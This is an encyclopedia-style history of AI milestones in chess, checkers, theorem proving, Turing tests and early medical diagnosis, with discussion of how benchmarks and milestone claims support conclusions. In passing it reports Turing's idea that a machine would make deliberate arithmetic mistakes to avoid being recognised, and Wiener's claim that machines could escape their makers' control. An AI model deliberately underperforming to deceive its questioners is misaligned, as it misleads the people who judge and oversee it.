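# AI milestones in games, theorem proving and medical diagnosis: how they were defined and what they were taken to show

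## What a milestone claim consists of

Since the middle of the twentieth century, the public history of artificial intelligence (AI) has consisted largely of milestones, such as a program beating a strong chess player, proving a theorem, or identifying a patient's disease as accurately as a doctor. The researchers, companies and journalists who announce these results usually add a conclusion about what machines can now do, or soon will, beyond the task in question, and most of the argument has been about that conclusion.

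A milestone claim is a statement that a machine's result marks a notable advance. One of the best known dates from 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match of six games. The Computer History Museum, in an essay on games and AI, recounts that people compared the result to the moon landing, because computers now seemed able to beat humans at thinking. The claim has five parts:

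- The task is what the machine did. Deep Blue played chess.
- The bar is the level of performance that was to count as success, in this case winning a match against the reigning world champion.
- The comparator is the person, group or program against which people measure the machine. Here it was Kasparov.
- The conditions are the rules of the test: time, tools, the information open to each side, and who judges. The match had six games, played against the clock.
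- The inference is the step from success at the task to a conclusion about other tasks or about intelligence. In 1997 it ran from chess to thought.

A critic can dispute any of these. Chess may be the wrong task. According to the museum's essay, the founders of AI inherited a philosophical tradition that ranked logic above bodily, emotional and social skill, and someone who rejects that ranking has no reason to treat chess as a high point of intelligence. The bar may be too low, since Deep Blue won only two of the six games, lost one and drew three, and the weaker side can win a short match. Kasparov was a strong opponent, but a critic can argue that he played below his strength that week and was therefore a weaker comparator than his title suggests. The conditions may have favored Deep Blue, since IBM's team could study many years of Kasparov's published games and adjust the program between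 rounds, while he had no record of the machine's recent play.

Playing more chess can settle such objections to the bar, the comparator and the conditions. Programs have since become so much stronger than any human player that the winner would no longer be in doubt, whatever one thinks of the 1997 match. But more games can't settle whether winning at chess shows intelligence. Deep Blue won mainly by speed, and the museum's essay reports that its creators did not call it intelligent. They said that in a burning building Kasparov would run out and the machine would stay where it was. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had once thought chess a central problem of the field. After the match he complained that computer chess had produced no new theory of how to imitate human intelligence.

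### Why games, proofs and diagnoses

Games suited early computers because they have fixed rules, few pieces and a clear winner, so it is easy to tell whether a program has met the bar. Chess also had prestige. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) noted that many people thought a very abstract activity like chess was the best place to start if machines were to compete with men intellectually. He also made the case for giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English as one would teach a child, and said he did not know which approach was right.

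Chess also shows a difficulty that arises in most of the other tasks. A program can look for a good move by brute-force search, which examines very many possibilities with little selection. With 38 legal moves in each position, the figure used in the museum's essay, looking four turns ahead involves about two million sequences, and each further turn multiplies that number by 38. The alternative is to search selectively with heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search towards promising possibilities without guaranteeing success. A heuristic that discards moves that look bad saves a great deal of work, but it also discards the occasional brilliant move that looks bad.

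A mathematical proof leads from accepted starting points to a theorem by steps that each follow from what came before. Finding a proof may take years, but checking it is usually much quicker, and its correctness does not depend on the reputation of whoever found it. A formal proof spells out every step in a language exact enough for a computer to check. Many mathematicians write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker. A successful check establishes that the theorem follows from the starting points, but people still have to judge whether its formal statement matches what mathematicians meant and whether it was worth proving.

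Diagnosis has no equivalent of a game's final result or a proof checker. It attracted milestone claims because it is prized expert work that takes many years to learn, and because a machine that did it well would be useful immediately. A biopsy or an autopsy may settle what a patient had, but in many cases the best available answer is the agreement of specialists, and specialists disagree. When doctors supply the answers, they are both the standard for marking and the group the program is compared with, and a program that disagrees with them is marked wrong even when it is right.

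### Turing's imitation game

The classic source for judging machines by their performance is "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He opened with the question of whether machines can think but set it aside within a page. Answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would take something like a Gallup poll, he wrote, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when the man played.

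The bar is therefore the success rate of a human impostor. People often say instead that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges in five minutes. That figure comes from a forecast elsewhere in Turing's paper that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games, points out that this was a prediction, not part of the criterion. Later in his paper Turing also gave the woman's part to a man, and in most later versions, known as the Turing test, the judge only has to tell a machine from a person.

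Turing's imitation game is much broader than a chess match. The interrogator may raise almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. (The witness takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by a hundred. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing expects a machine to make such mistakes deliberately, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it is a machine.) The game therefore directly tests much of what has to be inferred from other milestones.

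Large language models now pass versions of Turing's test. These are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a great many internal numbers. They learn to predict text, and people can then use them for many different tasks. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes the work of Cameron Jones and colleagues, published in 2026, as the first to find that judges in Turing's set-up took models for human as often as they took real humans for human. *Who are you?* reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was prompted to adopt a persona. In an earlier experiment, the older GPT-4 reached 49.7% with its best prompt, against 66% for human participants. Judges in that experiment talked to one partner at a time, so GPT-4 fell short of the human rate. A rate near 50% would mean a tie if judges had to choose between a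 person and a machine.

The result depends on the judges as much as on the arrangement of the test. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the test in Finnish and predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, because little of the text such models train on is Finnish. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human, and those who relied on linguistic cues were wrong more often than right. The model passed under the researchers' preregistered rule, which required that the judges' accuracy not differ significantly from chance. This rule is lenient with so few verdicts, because the model would have failed only if the judges had been right about twice as often as wrong. Segersven and Henttonen think the test compares a model with a particular community of judges and no longer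 measures intelligence as such.

### What a machine does and how it does it

In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator sees only replies. By this standard, a machine that behaves well enough counts as intelligent, however it works inside. But Turing granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so do badly at the game, which means that failure proves little.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. We observe other people's behaviour and adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason to ask more of a machine that could defend its sonnet under questioning. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, objects that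 when a person reports pain, we also know that the person has a nervous system, a childhood and an evolutionary history like our own, which supports the inference from the words to the state, whereas with a machine we have only the words.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to show that even perfect behaviour is not enough to make a machine intelligent. He imagined programmers with unlimited time and money going through every conversation that two people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number, and storing all those in which one party's contributions make sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints the next line. After the interrogator replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and it continues in this way until the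 hour ends. The machine would answer anything sensibly, but Block concluded that it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer had thought of every clever remark in advance.

In his other example, a man called Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so anyone who watched only the moves would think he was a genius.

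No one could build the conversation machine, so Block's opponents can fairly ask how much a merely conceivable device proves. Block answered that a definition of intelligence has to hold for conceivable cases too. In another reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, without any appeal to its inner processes. Block did not require a machine to work as people do, and he allowed that Martians with a quite different psychology could be intelligent. He ruled out only one kind of process, the replaying of other people's answers, and admitted that he could not say what richer kind intelligence needs. Unlike Jones, Deep Blue computed its own moves, apart from those in its library of stored openings and endings. Block's argument leaves open whether its very fast search is rich enough to count as intelligence.

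Both views are still current. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* from behavioural evidence that AI has already reached human level (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, 2026). Konigsberg complains that when a model passes a medical licensing examination, people report that it "demonstrates medical reasoning", though the score shows only that it reached correct answers by unknown means. Turing had noticed a related habit in the sceptics of his day, who thought a mechanical feat "rather base" once they learned the method behind it. This is close to what later writers call the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

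### Benchmarks and what a score supports

Matches against champions are rare and expensive, so for routine comparisons researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) observed that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as "foundational milestones" on the way to general AI, and argued that no finite collection of problems can represent general ability.

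The problems are a proxy, something researchers can measure in place of what they want to know. GSM8K, for instance, was meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of grade-school word problems, and a model scores when its answer exactly matches the stored one. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with the help of 29 experts. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 32% included a human baseline, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

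Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) detect saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They found nearly half of 60 language benchmarks saturated. Models can all pass the human score without saturating a benchmark, since their scores may still differ clearly from one another.

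A test score supports conclusions beyond the test's own problems only when combined with further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yield the inference I. The most modest inference is that a model would do about as well on new problems of the same kind. It holds if the test problems played no part in building the model, are a random sample, and are numerous enough. The conclusion that the model would do well on other tests of the same ability requires evidence that its performance is steady across such tests. A conclusion about the ability itself requires an argument that the problems and the scoring rule capture it. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare these steps to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one may be enough to invalidate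 the conclusion.

ImageNet is a benchmark for recognising what a photograph shows. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The scores were therefore decent evidence that one model was better than another, but much weaker evidence of how well either would classify pictures from other sources.

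## Chess and logic as the first tests of machine thought, 1950 to 1973

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote the first published article on programming a computer to play chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) appeared in March 1950, seven months before Turing's paper on the imitation game. Shannon granted that the problem might have no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help with similar problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating between languages, orchestrating a melody and making logical deductions.

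Chess suited Shannon because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its separate squares and moves fit the way a digital computer stores information. People also generally believed that playing it well required thinking. Shannon argued that a machine that played well would therefore force them either to accept that thinking could be mechanical or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of computer chess, Ensmenger (2011) takes this to mean that a computer able to play chess would be intelligent, or at least a close imitation of intelligence. But Shannon recommended neither choice, and many critics of later milestones have narrowed the concept.

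Shannon also recalled Edgar Allan Poe's argument about a strong chess-playing "automaton" that showmen exhibited in the nineteenth century. Poe concluded that it concealed a human player, partly because it sometimes lost and he thought a real machine would win every game. He was right about the hidden player, but Shannon pointed out that this reasoning was flawed, since a machine that wins occasionally is much easier to build than one that always wins.

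### How a program chooses a move

Chess has no hidden information and no element of chance, so with perfect play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A machine could in principle find out which by following every line of play to its end. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly a thousand continuations for one move by each side and 10<sup>120</sup> for a game of 40 moves. At a million continuations a second, the machine would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Shannon also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every possible position, but it would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries. Block later imagined a similar machine for conversation.

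A practical program therefore has to stop searching early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's example of an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It gives 200 for the king, so that losing the king outweighs everything else. It deducts half a point for each of several kinds of weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's, so a positive score favours White.

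The program combines these estimates by a procedure called minimax. For one move by each side, with White to play, it works as follows:

1. The program lists White's legal moves and, for each of them, Black's legal replies.
2. It scores every position that results.
3. For each White move it keeps the lowest score, on the assumption that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White.
4. It plays the move whose lowest score is highest.

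Shannon illustrated this with a position in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores in the table below are his, and the other numbers are invented to fit them.

| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +4 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +2 | −6 | +8 | −6 |

White plays A rather than C, which leads to +8 only if Black blunders. To look further ahead, the program starts from the final positions and works back to the present one. It takes the lowest score where Black is to move and the highest where White is to move.

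A shortcut known as alpha-beta pruning makes much of this work unnecessary. It does not appear in Shannon's paper. Ensmenger credits it to a 1958 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, and adds that several other people, including John McCarthy, seem to have found it at about the same time. Suppose the program goes through the table row by row. After it scores the replies to A, White can get at least +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or worse whatever the other two replies lead to, and the program skips both. The first reply to C scores +2, so C could still be better than A, and the program continues. The second scores −6, which rules C out, so the program skips the third. It still chooses A, after scoring six positions instead of nine.

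The saving grows quickly with depth. If each position has *b* legal moves and the program looks *d* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one side's move), full minimax scores *b<sup>d</sup>* positions. If the best moves are examined first and *d* is even, alpha-beta scores only 2*b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> − 1. For 30 moves and four half-moves, that is 1,799 positions instead of 810,000. Alpha-beta always gives the position the same value as full minimax, which a heuristic that discards moves because they look bad cannot guarantee.

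### Type A and Type B programs

Shannon called a program Type A if it followed every line of play to the same depth. He expected such a program to be slow, because three moves by each side produce about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond per position. He also expected it to play badly. For instance, if a line ends with White's queen taking Black's, the program counts White a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture.

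Shannon's Type B program would follow captures, checks and other forcing lines until the position became quiet, and drop pointless lines early. Strong players do something similar. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in one case Shannon cited, the master considered 16 lines and only 44 positions.

Shannon's stated reasons for preferring Type B had more to do with efficiency than with imitating human thought. He thought that a little selection would save a great deal of calculation. Ensmenger presents Type B as Shannon's preferred way of imitating human thought, but Shannon denied that he wanted to design the program "in our own image". He wrote that a computer should calculate more than a person does, since it is fast and accurate but poor at recognising familiar situations.

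Shannon's preferred approach, Type B, was the more popular one until the 1970s, when faster computers and better search methods made Type A programs stronger, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Most programs now are closer to Type A, with some selection added. Shannon's low opinion of Type A was reasonable given the computers he had in mind and his lack of alpha-beta pruning.

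### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon thought the chief weakness of his design was that the program would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested that a second program might adjust the numbers in the evaluation function based on game results, but he thought the methods proposed until then were not very practical. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, made a version of this idea work in checkers (draughts). His program was running before the Logic Theorist, the theorem-proving program that many historians count as the first work of AI. Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, considers Samuel's program arguably the first to use machine learning, and the first to learn by playing against itself.

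Samuel described two kinds of learning in a 1959 paper. In rote learning, the program stored positions with the scores its search had produced. When a later search reached a stored position, the program could use the saved score, which already reflected several moves of looking ahead, making the new search effectively deeper. In the second kind, the program compared its immediate estimate of a position with the score it got by looking ahead. If they differed, it changed the weights in its evaluation function to bring the estimate closer to the search score. One copy of the program adjusted its weights this way while playing against a copy with fixed weights. When the learning copy proved better, its weights replaced those of the other copy.

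Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play better checkers than its programmer after only eight or ten hours of play. This was evidence against the common view that a machine can do only what its programmer knows how to do. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, went further and used the program to argue that machines could escape their makers' control. Samuel, who had supplied the list of features that the program weighed, published a rebuttal insisting that the machine had no will of its own and that its results all came from what people had put into it.

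In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former state champion, and newspapers and textbooks repeated the result for years. The win overstated the program's strength. In 1966 Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, two of the world's leading players, won all eight of their games against it. Brainwagon's *Claude Shannon on Chess* (2007) describes the program as never very strong but highly influential in machine learning. Its importance comes from its learning method rather than from the opponents it beat.

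### The Logic Theorist

Simon, then a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and Newell and Shaw, both at the RAND Corporation, wanted to use computers to simulate human thinking. According to Lewis's *Problem-Solving*, a review of Simon's autobiography, Simon and Newell began with geometry and chess, but turned to logic when they realised how much both depend on perception, which was harder to simulate than anything else. Logic became an early test of machine thought partly because it left out this difficult part of thinking.

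The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Its second chapter deals with statements built from "not", "or" and "implies". O'Leary (1991), in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, notes that the logician Martin Davis had written a theorem-proving program for simple arithmetic in 1954, before the Logic Theorist, but did not publish his results.

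In January 1956 Simon told a class that over Christmas he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine", though no computer had yet run it. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Simon's memory of an evening that month when he gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students and gave each of them a card holding one of the program's routines or part of its memory. The group then acted the program out. According to many accounts, Newell and Simon brought a working program to the Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956, which gave the field its name. Shrager repeats this in his paper's introduction but corrects it in the historical section, where he writes that the program had only been simulated by hand at the time of the workshop and that the machine proofs date from late 1956 and 1957.

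The Logic Theorist usually worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It had several methods:

- In substitution, it replaced the letters in an axiom or an earlier theorem with other expressions, to see whether the result matched the goal.
- In detachment, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B was the goal, and then tried to prove A.
- In chaining, it tried to prove "A implies C" by finding a known theorem "A implies B" and then attempting "B implies C", or by doing the same from the other end.
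- In replacement, it exchanged an expression for an equivalent one. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", for example, so the program could swap one for the other.

The proof of theorem 2.01 combines substitution and replacement. The theorem is that if p implies not-p, then not-p. One of the axioms is (A ∨ A) → A, where ∨ stands for "or" and → for "implies". Substituting ¬p ("not-p") for A gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. By the definition of implication, ¬p ∨ ¬p is the same as p → ¬p, and replacing it produces the theorem, (p → ¬p) → ¬p.

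Most theorems took more steps, and at each step the program had many possible subproblems to try. It used heuristics to pick out expressions similar enough to the goal to be worth pursuing, and it stopped when it reached a limit on time or memory. It stored each theorem it proved for use in later proofs.

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, and it proved 38. It ran out of time or memory on most of the other 14, though they knew that one was beyond the program's methods and believed the same of another. Shrager recently reran the program from a teaching version published in 1963. With a limit of 20,000 machine cycles on each attempt, it proved 16 of 23 theorems. The code and the list of theorems both differ from those of 1957, so this doesn't reproduce the original result, but the success rate is similar.

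The Logic Theorist's proof of theorem 2.85 attracted special attention. The theorem is that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Whitehead and Russell had used six steps and three earlier theorems to prove it, and the Logic Theorist's proof was shorter. Simon sent the proof to Russell, who replied that he was delighted by this example of "the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me". Shrager reads the reply as sincere, while Lewis finds it sardonic and thinks Simon missed the joke.

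The Logic Theorist's creators also submitted the proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, they had listed the program as a co-author, and the journal would not publish a paper written partly by a machine. Pratt (2011), in an online discussion among logicians titled *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, found conflicting accounts, including one in which the editor objected that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not worth publishing. He could not confirm this in the book that Wikipedia cited for it, and asked whether anyone knew the exact reason. He did think the theorem was too trivial to interest professional logicians. Checking it takes only two cases. If p is true, the conclusion is true. If p is false, both halves of the theorem reduce to "q implies r".

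### Wang's systematic method

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote three programs for an IBM 704 computer. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) reported that one of them proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia*. The run took about 37 minutes, of which less than three were spent on proving and the rest on reading the problems and printing the proofs. The program took less than five minutes on the 52 theorems that the Logic Theorist had attempted, or less than half a minute without input and printing.

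Wang's program used almost no selection. It wrote each theorem as two lists separated by an arrow, meaning that if everything on the left is true, then at least one item on the right is true. It then removed one logical connective at a time by fixed rules. Theorem 2.45 says that if "p or q" is false, then p is false, and the proof runs as follows:

1. ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p
2. → ¬p, p ∨ q
3. p → p ∨ q
4. p → p, q

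An expression that begins with "not" moves to the other side and loses its "not", which gives lines 2 and 3. An "or" on the right splits into its two parts, which gives line 4. Line 4 has the letter p on both sides, so the statement must be true. Because each step removes a connective, the process always ends. If any final line has no letter that appears on both sides, the original statement is not a theorem, and that line supplies a counterexample.

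The Logic Theorist had taken 12 minutes on the same theorem. The computers may account for part of the difference, and Wang granted that people would call the comparison unfair because the approaches were so different. He still thought it revealed "a fundamental inadequacy" in the work of Newell, Shaw and Simon. They had defended heuristics by arguing that an automatic procedure would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang's procedure proved it in less than a quarter of a second, and he complained that they had made heuristics look good by comparing them with an especially inefficient alternative. He also suspected that "heuristic", which suggests discovery, often meant only a partial method with no guarantee of success, and he proposed "strategy" instead.

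Newell, Shaw and Simon could reply that their aim was different. Davis (2011), in the same discussion as Pratt, observed that Wang's program took only the statements of the theorems and did not produce proofs in the style of Whitehead and Russell. Pratt thought that Newell and Simon were asking how people might solve such problems when reasoning from prescribed axioms, whereas Wang wanted an efficient way to find proofs, using any suitable system. On this view, critics of the Logic Theorist should ask whether people reason by heuristics, and whether they use the ones in the program.

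Under this reply, the program can still stand as a psychological theory, but its 38 proofs no longer count as evidence for that theory. If a method that nobody takes for a model of human reasoning proves all 52 theorems, proving 38 of them does not show that a machine reasons like a person. The evidence would have to come from comparing the program's steps, including its mistakes and dead ends, with those of people working on the same problems. Newell and Simon made such comparisons, which bear on their theory much more directly than the number of theorems proved.

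Wang's results also showed that the test was easier than it had looked. The logic of "not", "or" and "implies" has a mechanical procedure that settles every question. So does Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. Shannon had contrasted Nim with chess because a short calculation from the pile sizes shows who is winning, and Westinghouse had already built a machine that played it perfectly. The richer logic that adds "all" and "some" has no such general procedure, but Wang was surprised to find that every theorem of that kind in the chapters he studied belonged to a part of the logic that does have one. His unfinished program for that part proved 139 of 158 theorems, and he described small changes that would let it prove the rest.

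He did not think the same approach would be enough for all mathematics. He expected to need strategies for number theory, and he suggested that machines would be useful for filling in and checking the details of known proofs sooner than for discovering new ones. His remaining program formed about 14,000 logical statements in an hour and kept about 1,000 as non-trivial theorems. This disappointed him, because its crude tests had let too many trivial ones through. In 1960, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, he called his results slight so far but better than he had expected.

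### The predictions of 1957

While Wang was still to begin this work, Simon addressed a meeting of American operations researchers, specialists in the mathematics of planning and management. He had written the lecture with Newell, and they published it in January 1958. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces much of it. Simon contrasted well-structured problems, which a known calculation can solve, with the ill-structured ones that managers handle by judgement. He announced that researchers now had the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving, which both explained how people dealt with ill-structured problems and allowed computers to do so. He then made four predictions, each for the next ten years:

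1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of "computer programs, or of qualitative statements" about the characteristics of computer programs. 

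Simon added that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed. He predicted that their abilities would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

He admitted that there were still very few successful examples. His included the Logic Theorist, a program that learned to tell two letters apart, a computer that designed small electric motors, another that composed music, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that played rudimentary chess. He generalized from these few to everything that people think about. This depended on the assumptions that the same kind of heuristic would carry over from one problem to the next, and that what worked on small problems would work on large ones.

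The chess prediction was easy to check, and it failed. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The theorem prediction also missed its date, though people could argue over which theorems are important. The claim about the whole range of human problems had no date or test, so nothing that happened by 1967 could refute it. Simon never withdrew the predictions. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an exchange of emails with the computer scientist William Rapaport, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. His view is defensible if the predictions are judged only on which tasks machines would eventually perform, but he also said when this would happen and was wrong by decades.

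### Dreyfus and the match with Mac Hack

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, attacked these claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 paper for RAND. He saw game playing, translation and problem solving follow the same pattern of quick early success on simple cases, then unexpected difficulty and slow progress. Researchers treated the early success as a first step towards human intelligence, which assumes that more steps of the same kind will get there. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later compared this to trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, where the climber can report steady progress until he gets to the top.

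He also had a reason for expecting progress along this line to stop. A good chess player, he argued, first sees that some part of the board matters and only then calculates particular moves. The programs could only calculate, and more calculation would not give them a sense of what was relevant. People depend on that sense even more in ordinary life, where no rules fix in advance which facts might matter.

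Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. In 1967 AI researchers arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt and others at MIT, and he lost badly. According to Ensmenger, the newsletter of the computing association's AI group ran the headline that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Also in 1967, Mac Hack became the first program to defeat a human player in an official tournament.

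The game showed that Dreyfus's low opinion of chess programs was out of date, but it showed little else. He had never claimed to be a good player, and his argument did not depend on whether he could beat a computer. Ensmenger considers the defeat irrelevant to Dreyfus's larger critique. The game also did not vindicate pure calculation, since Mac Hack examined only the moves that its rules marked as plausible.

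The 1997 result is more of a problem for Dreyfus. More calculation of the same general kind did eventually produce a program that beat the world champion, without anything like a human sense of the board. His argument survives as an objection to generalizing from chess to other tasks, but it underestimated how far search could go in chess.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he concluded that AI had disappointed the hopes of the previous decades, and he gave one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program must consider multiplies with each further step, as in chess. A method that works well on a small demonstration can therefore become useless on a problem only twice as long.

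Lighthill thought that programs escaped this difficulty mainly when people supplied detailed knowledge of a particular subject. He accepted that chess programs played as well as experienced amateurs, but he attributed much of this to the human knowledge of chess in their evaluation functions. If he was right, success at one task gave little reason to expect success at another, because the knowledge would not transfer. This contradicts Simon and Newell's claim about the range of human problems.

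People who worked on games already knew about the combinatorial explosion. Shannon's 10<sup>120</sup> continuations are an example of it, and heuristics and alpha-beta were both attempts to control it. Alpha-beta can halve the exponent, which saves a lot of computation, but the number of positions still grows exponentially. Chess programs became strong despite this growth because a player who sees a limited number of moves ahead, and judges the resulting positions roughly, can still play very well. The early successes could not establish whether a similar compromise would work for other problems, which has to be tested case by case.

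### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

When the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for chess in 1965, he called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists had worked out much of the theory of inheritance using drosophila, a fruit fly that is simple, cheap and quick to breed. Simon and the psychologist William Chase published the comparison in 1973, writing that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

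Ensmenger takes the comparison further than its authors intended. Historians have shown that the fruit fly also shaped genetics, since it favoured questions about how traits pass between generations and drew attention away from how embryos develop. He argues that chess had a similar effect on AI. Researchers chose it partly for its exact rules, but checkers and Go have exact rules too. Chess also came with prestige, a standard notation, a large stock of recorded games, a system of ratings and a calendar of tournaments. These made progress easy to demonstrate at a time when other areas of AI had little to show, and after Lighthill's report that was worth a great deal. (Ensmenger places the report in the late 1970s, several years too late.)

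Tournaments rewarded winning, and programs that used deep minimax search won. The method was simple to program, tolerated errors, and let programmers improve one part without disturbing the others. It also got better with every new computer. Ensmenger describes this improvement as linear, which is true of the number of positions examined but not of how far ahead the program searches. With 30 moves in each position and no pruning, a computer has to be 30 times faster to search one half-move further. Still, hardware improved so quickly that programmers could count on a stronger program every few years without any new idea about thinking.

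In their 1958 paper on chess, Newell and Simon valued a program only as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought, so they cared why it chose a move as well as whether the move was good. Competition to win tournaments displaced this aim. McCarthy wrote in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time from 1910 onwards breeding fruit flies for racing, producing some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

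Ensmenger makes a strong case that tournaments steered computer chess towards deep search. His wider claim, that chess steered AI as a whole, is less well supported. Most of his evidence comes from chess programmers and their competitions, and he does not compare the funding or number of researchers in chess with those in other parts of the field. Researchers also worked on language, vision and expert knowledge in those years, often with methods that had little to do with minimax. His suggestion that Go would have led the field in another direction is a guess about what researchers would have done, though a plausible one, because Go has far more legal moves per position than chess and is harder to search deeply.

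People who value computer chess often describe it as one of the longest-running experiments in computer science. The task stayed the same for decades while the computers and methods changed, and researchers could measure the effect using human ratings. In few other areas of AI is it so clear how much of the improvement came from faster hardware and how much from better programs. Shannon thought exhaustive search would play badly, and Simon thought a champion program would reveal the core of human intellect. Strong programs later showed that both founders were wrong. In 1996 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had once believed that chess required thought, said he now realised that it did not, and compared computer chess to flying without flapping one's wings.

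## Diagnosis programs measured against doctors, 1959 to 1994

Medicine has a large body of detailed knowledge, which Lighthill thought programs needed. Since the 1950s, a few doctors and engineers had been asking how much of diagnosis a computer could do.

Robert Ledley, who had trained as a dentist and a physicist, and the radiologist Lee Lusted published two papers in 1959 that treated diagnosis as reasoning with explicit rules. A later commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, describes the first as the most important article on the subject before 1960. Ledley and Lusted began with logic. If disease X always causes a fever, and only X and Y cause a certain rash, then a patient with the rash but no fever must have Y. Because few findings are that decisive, they used probability to rank the diseases that logic had not ruled out. They considered the choice of treatment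 a further problem, in which the doctor must also weigh the consequences of being wrong. In the second paper, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis*, they admitted that there was wide interest but few studies, and that much work remained to test the methods under practical conditions.

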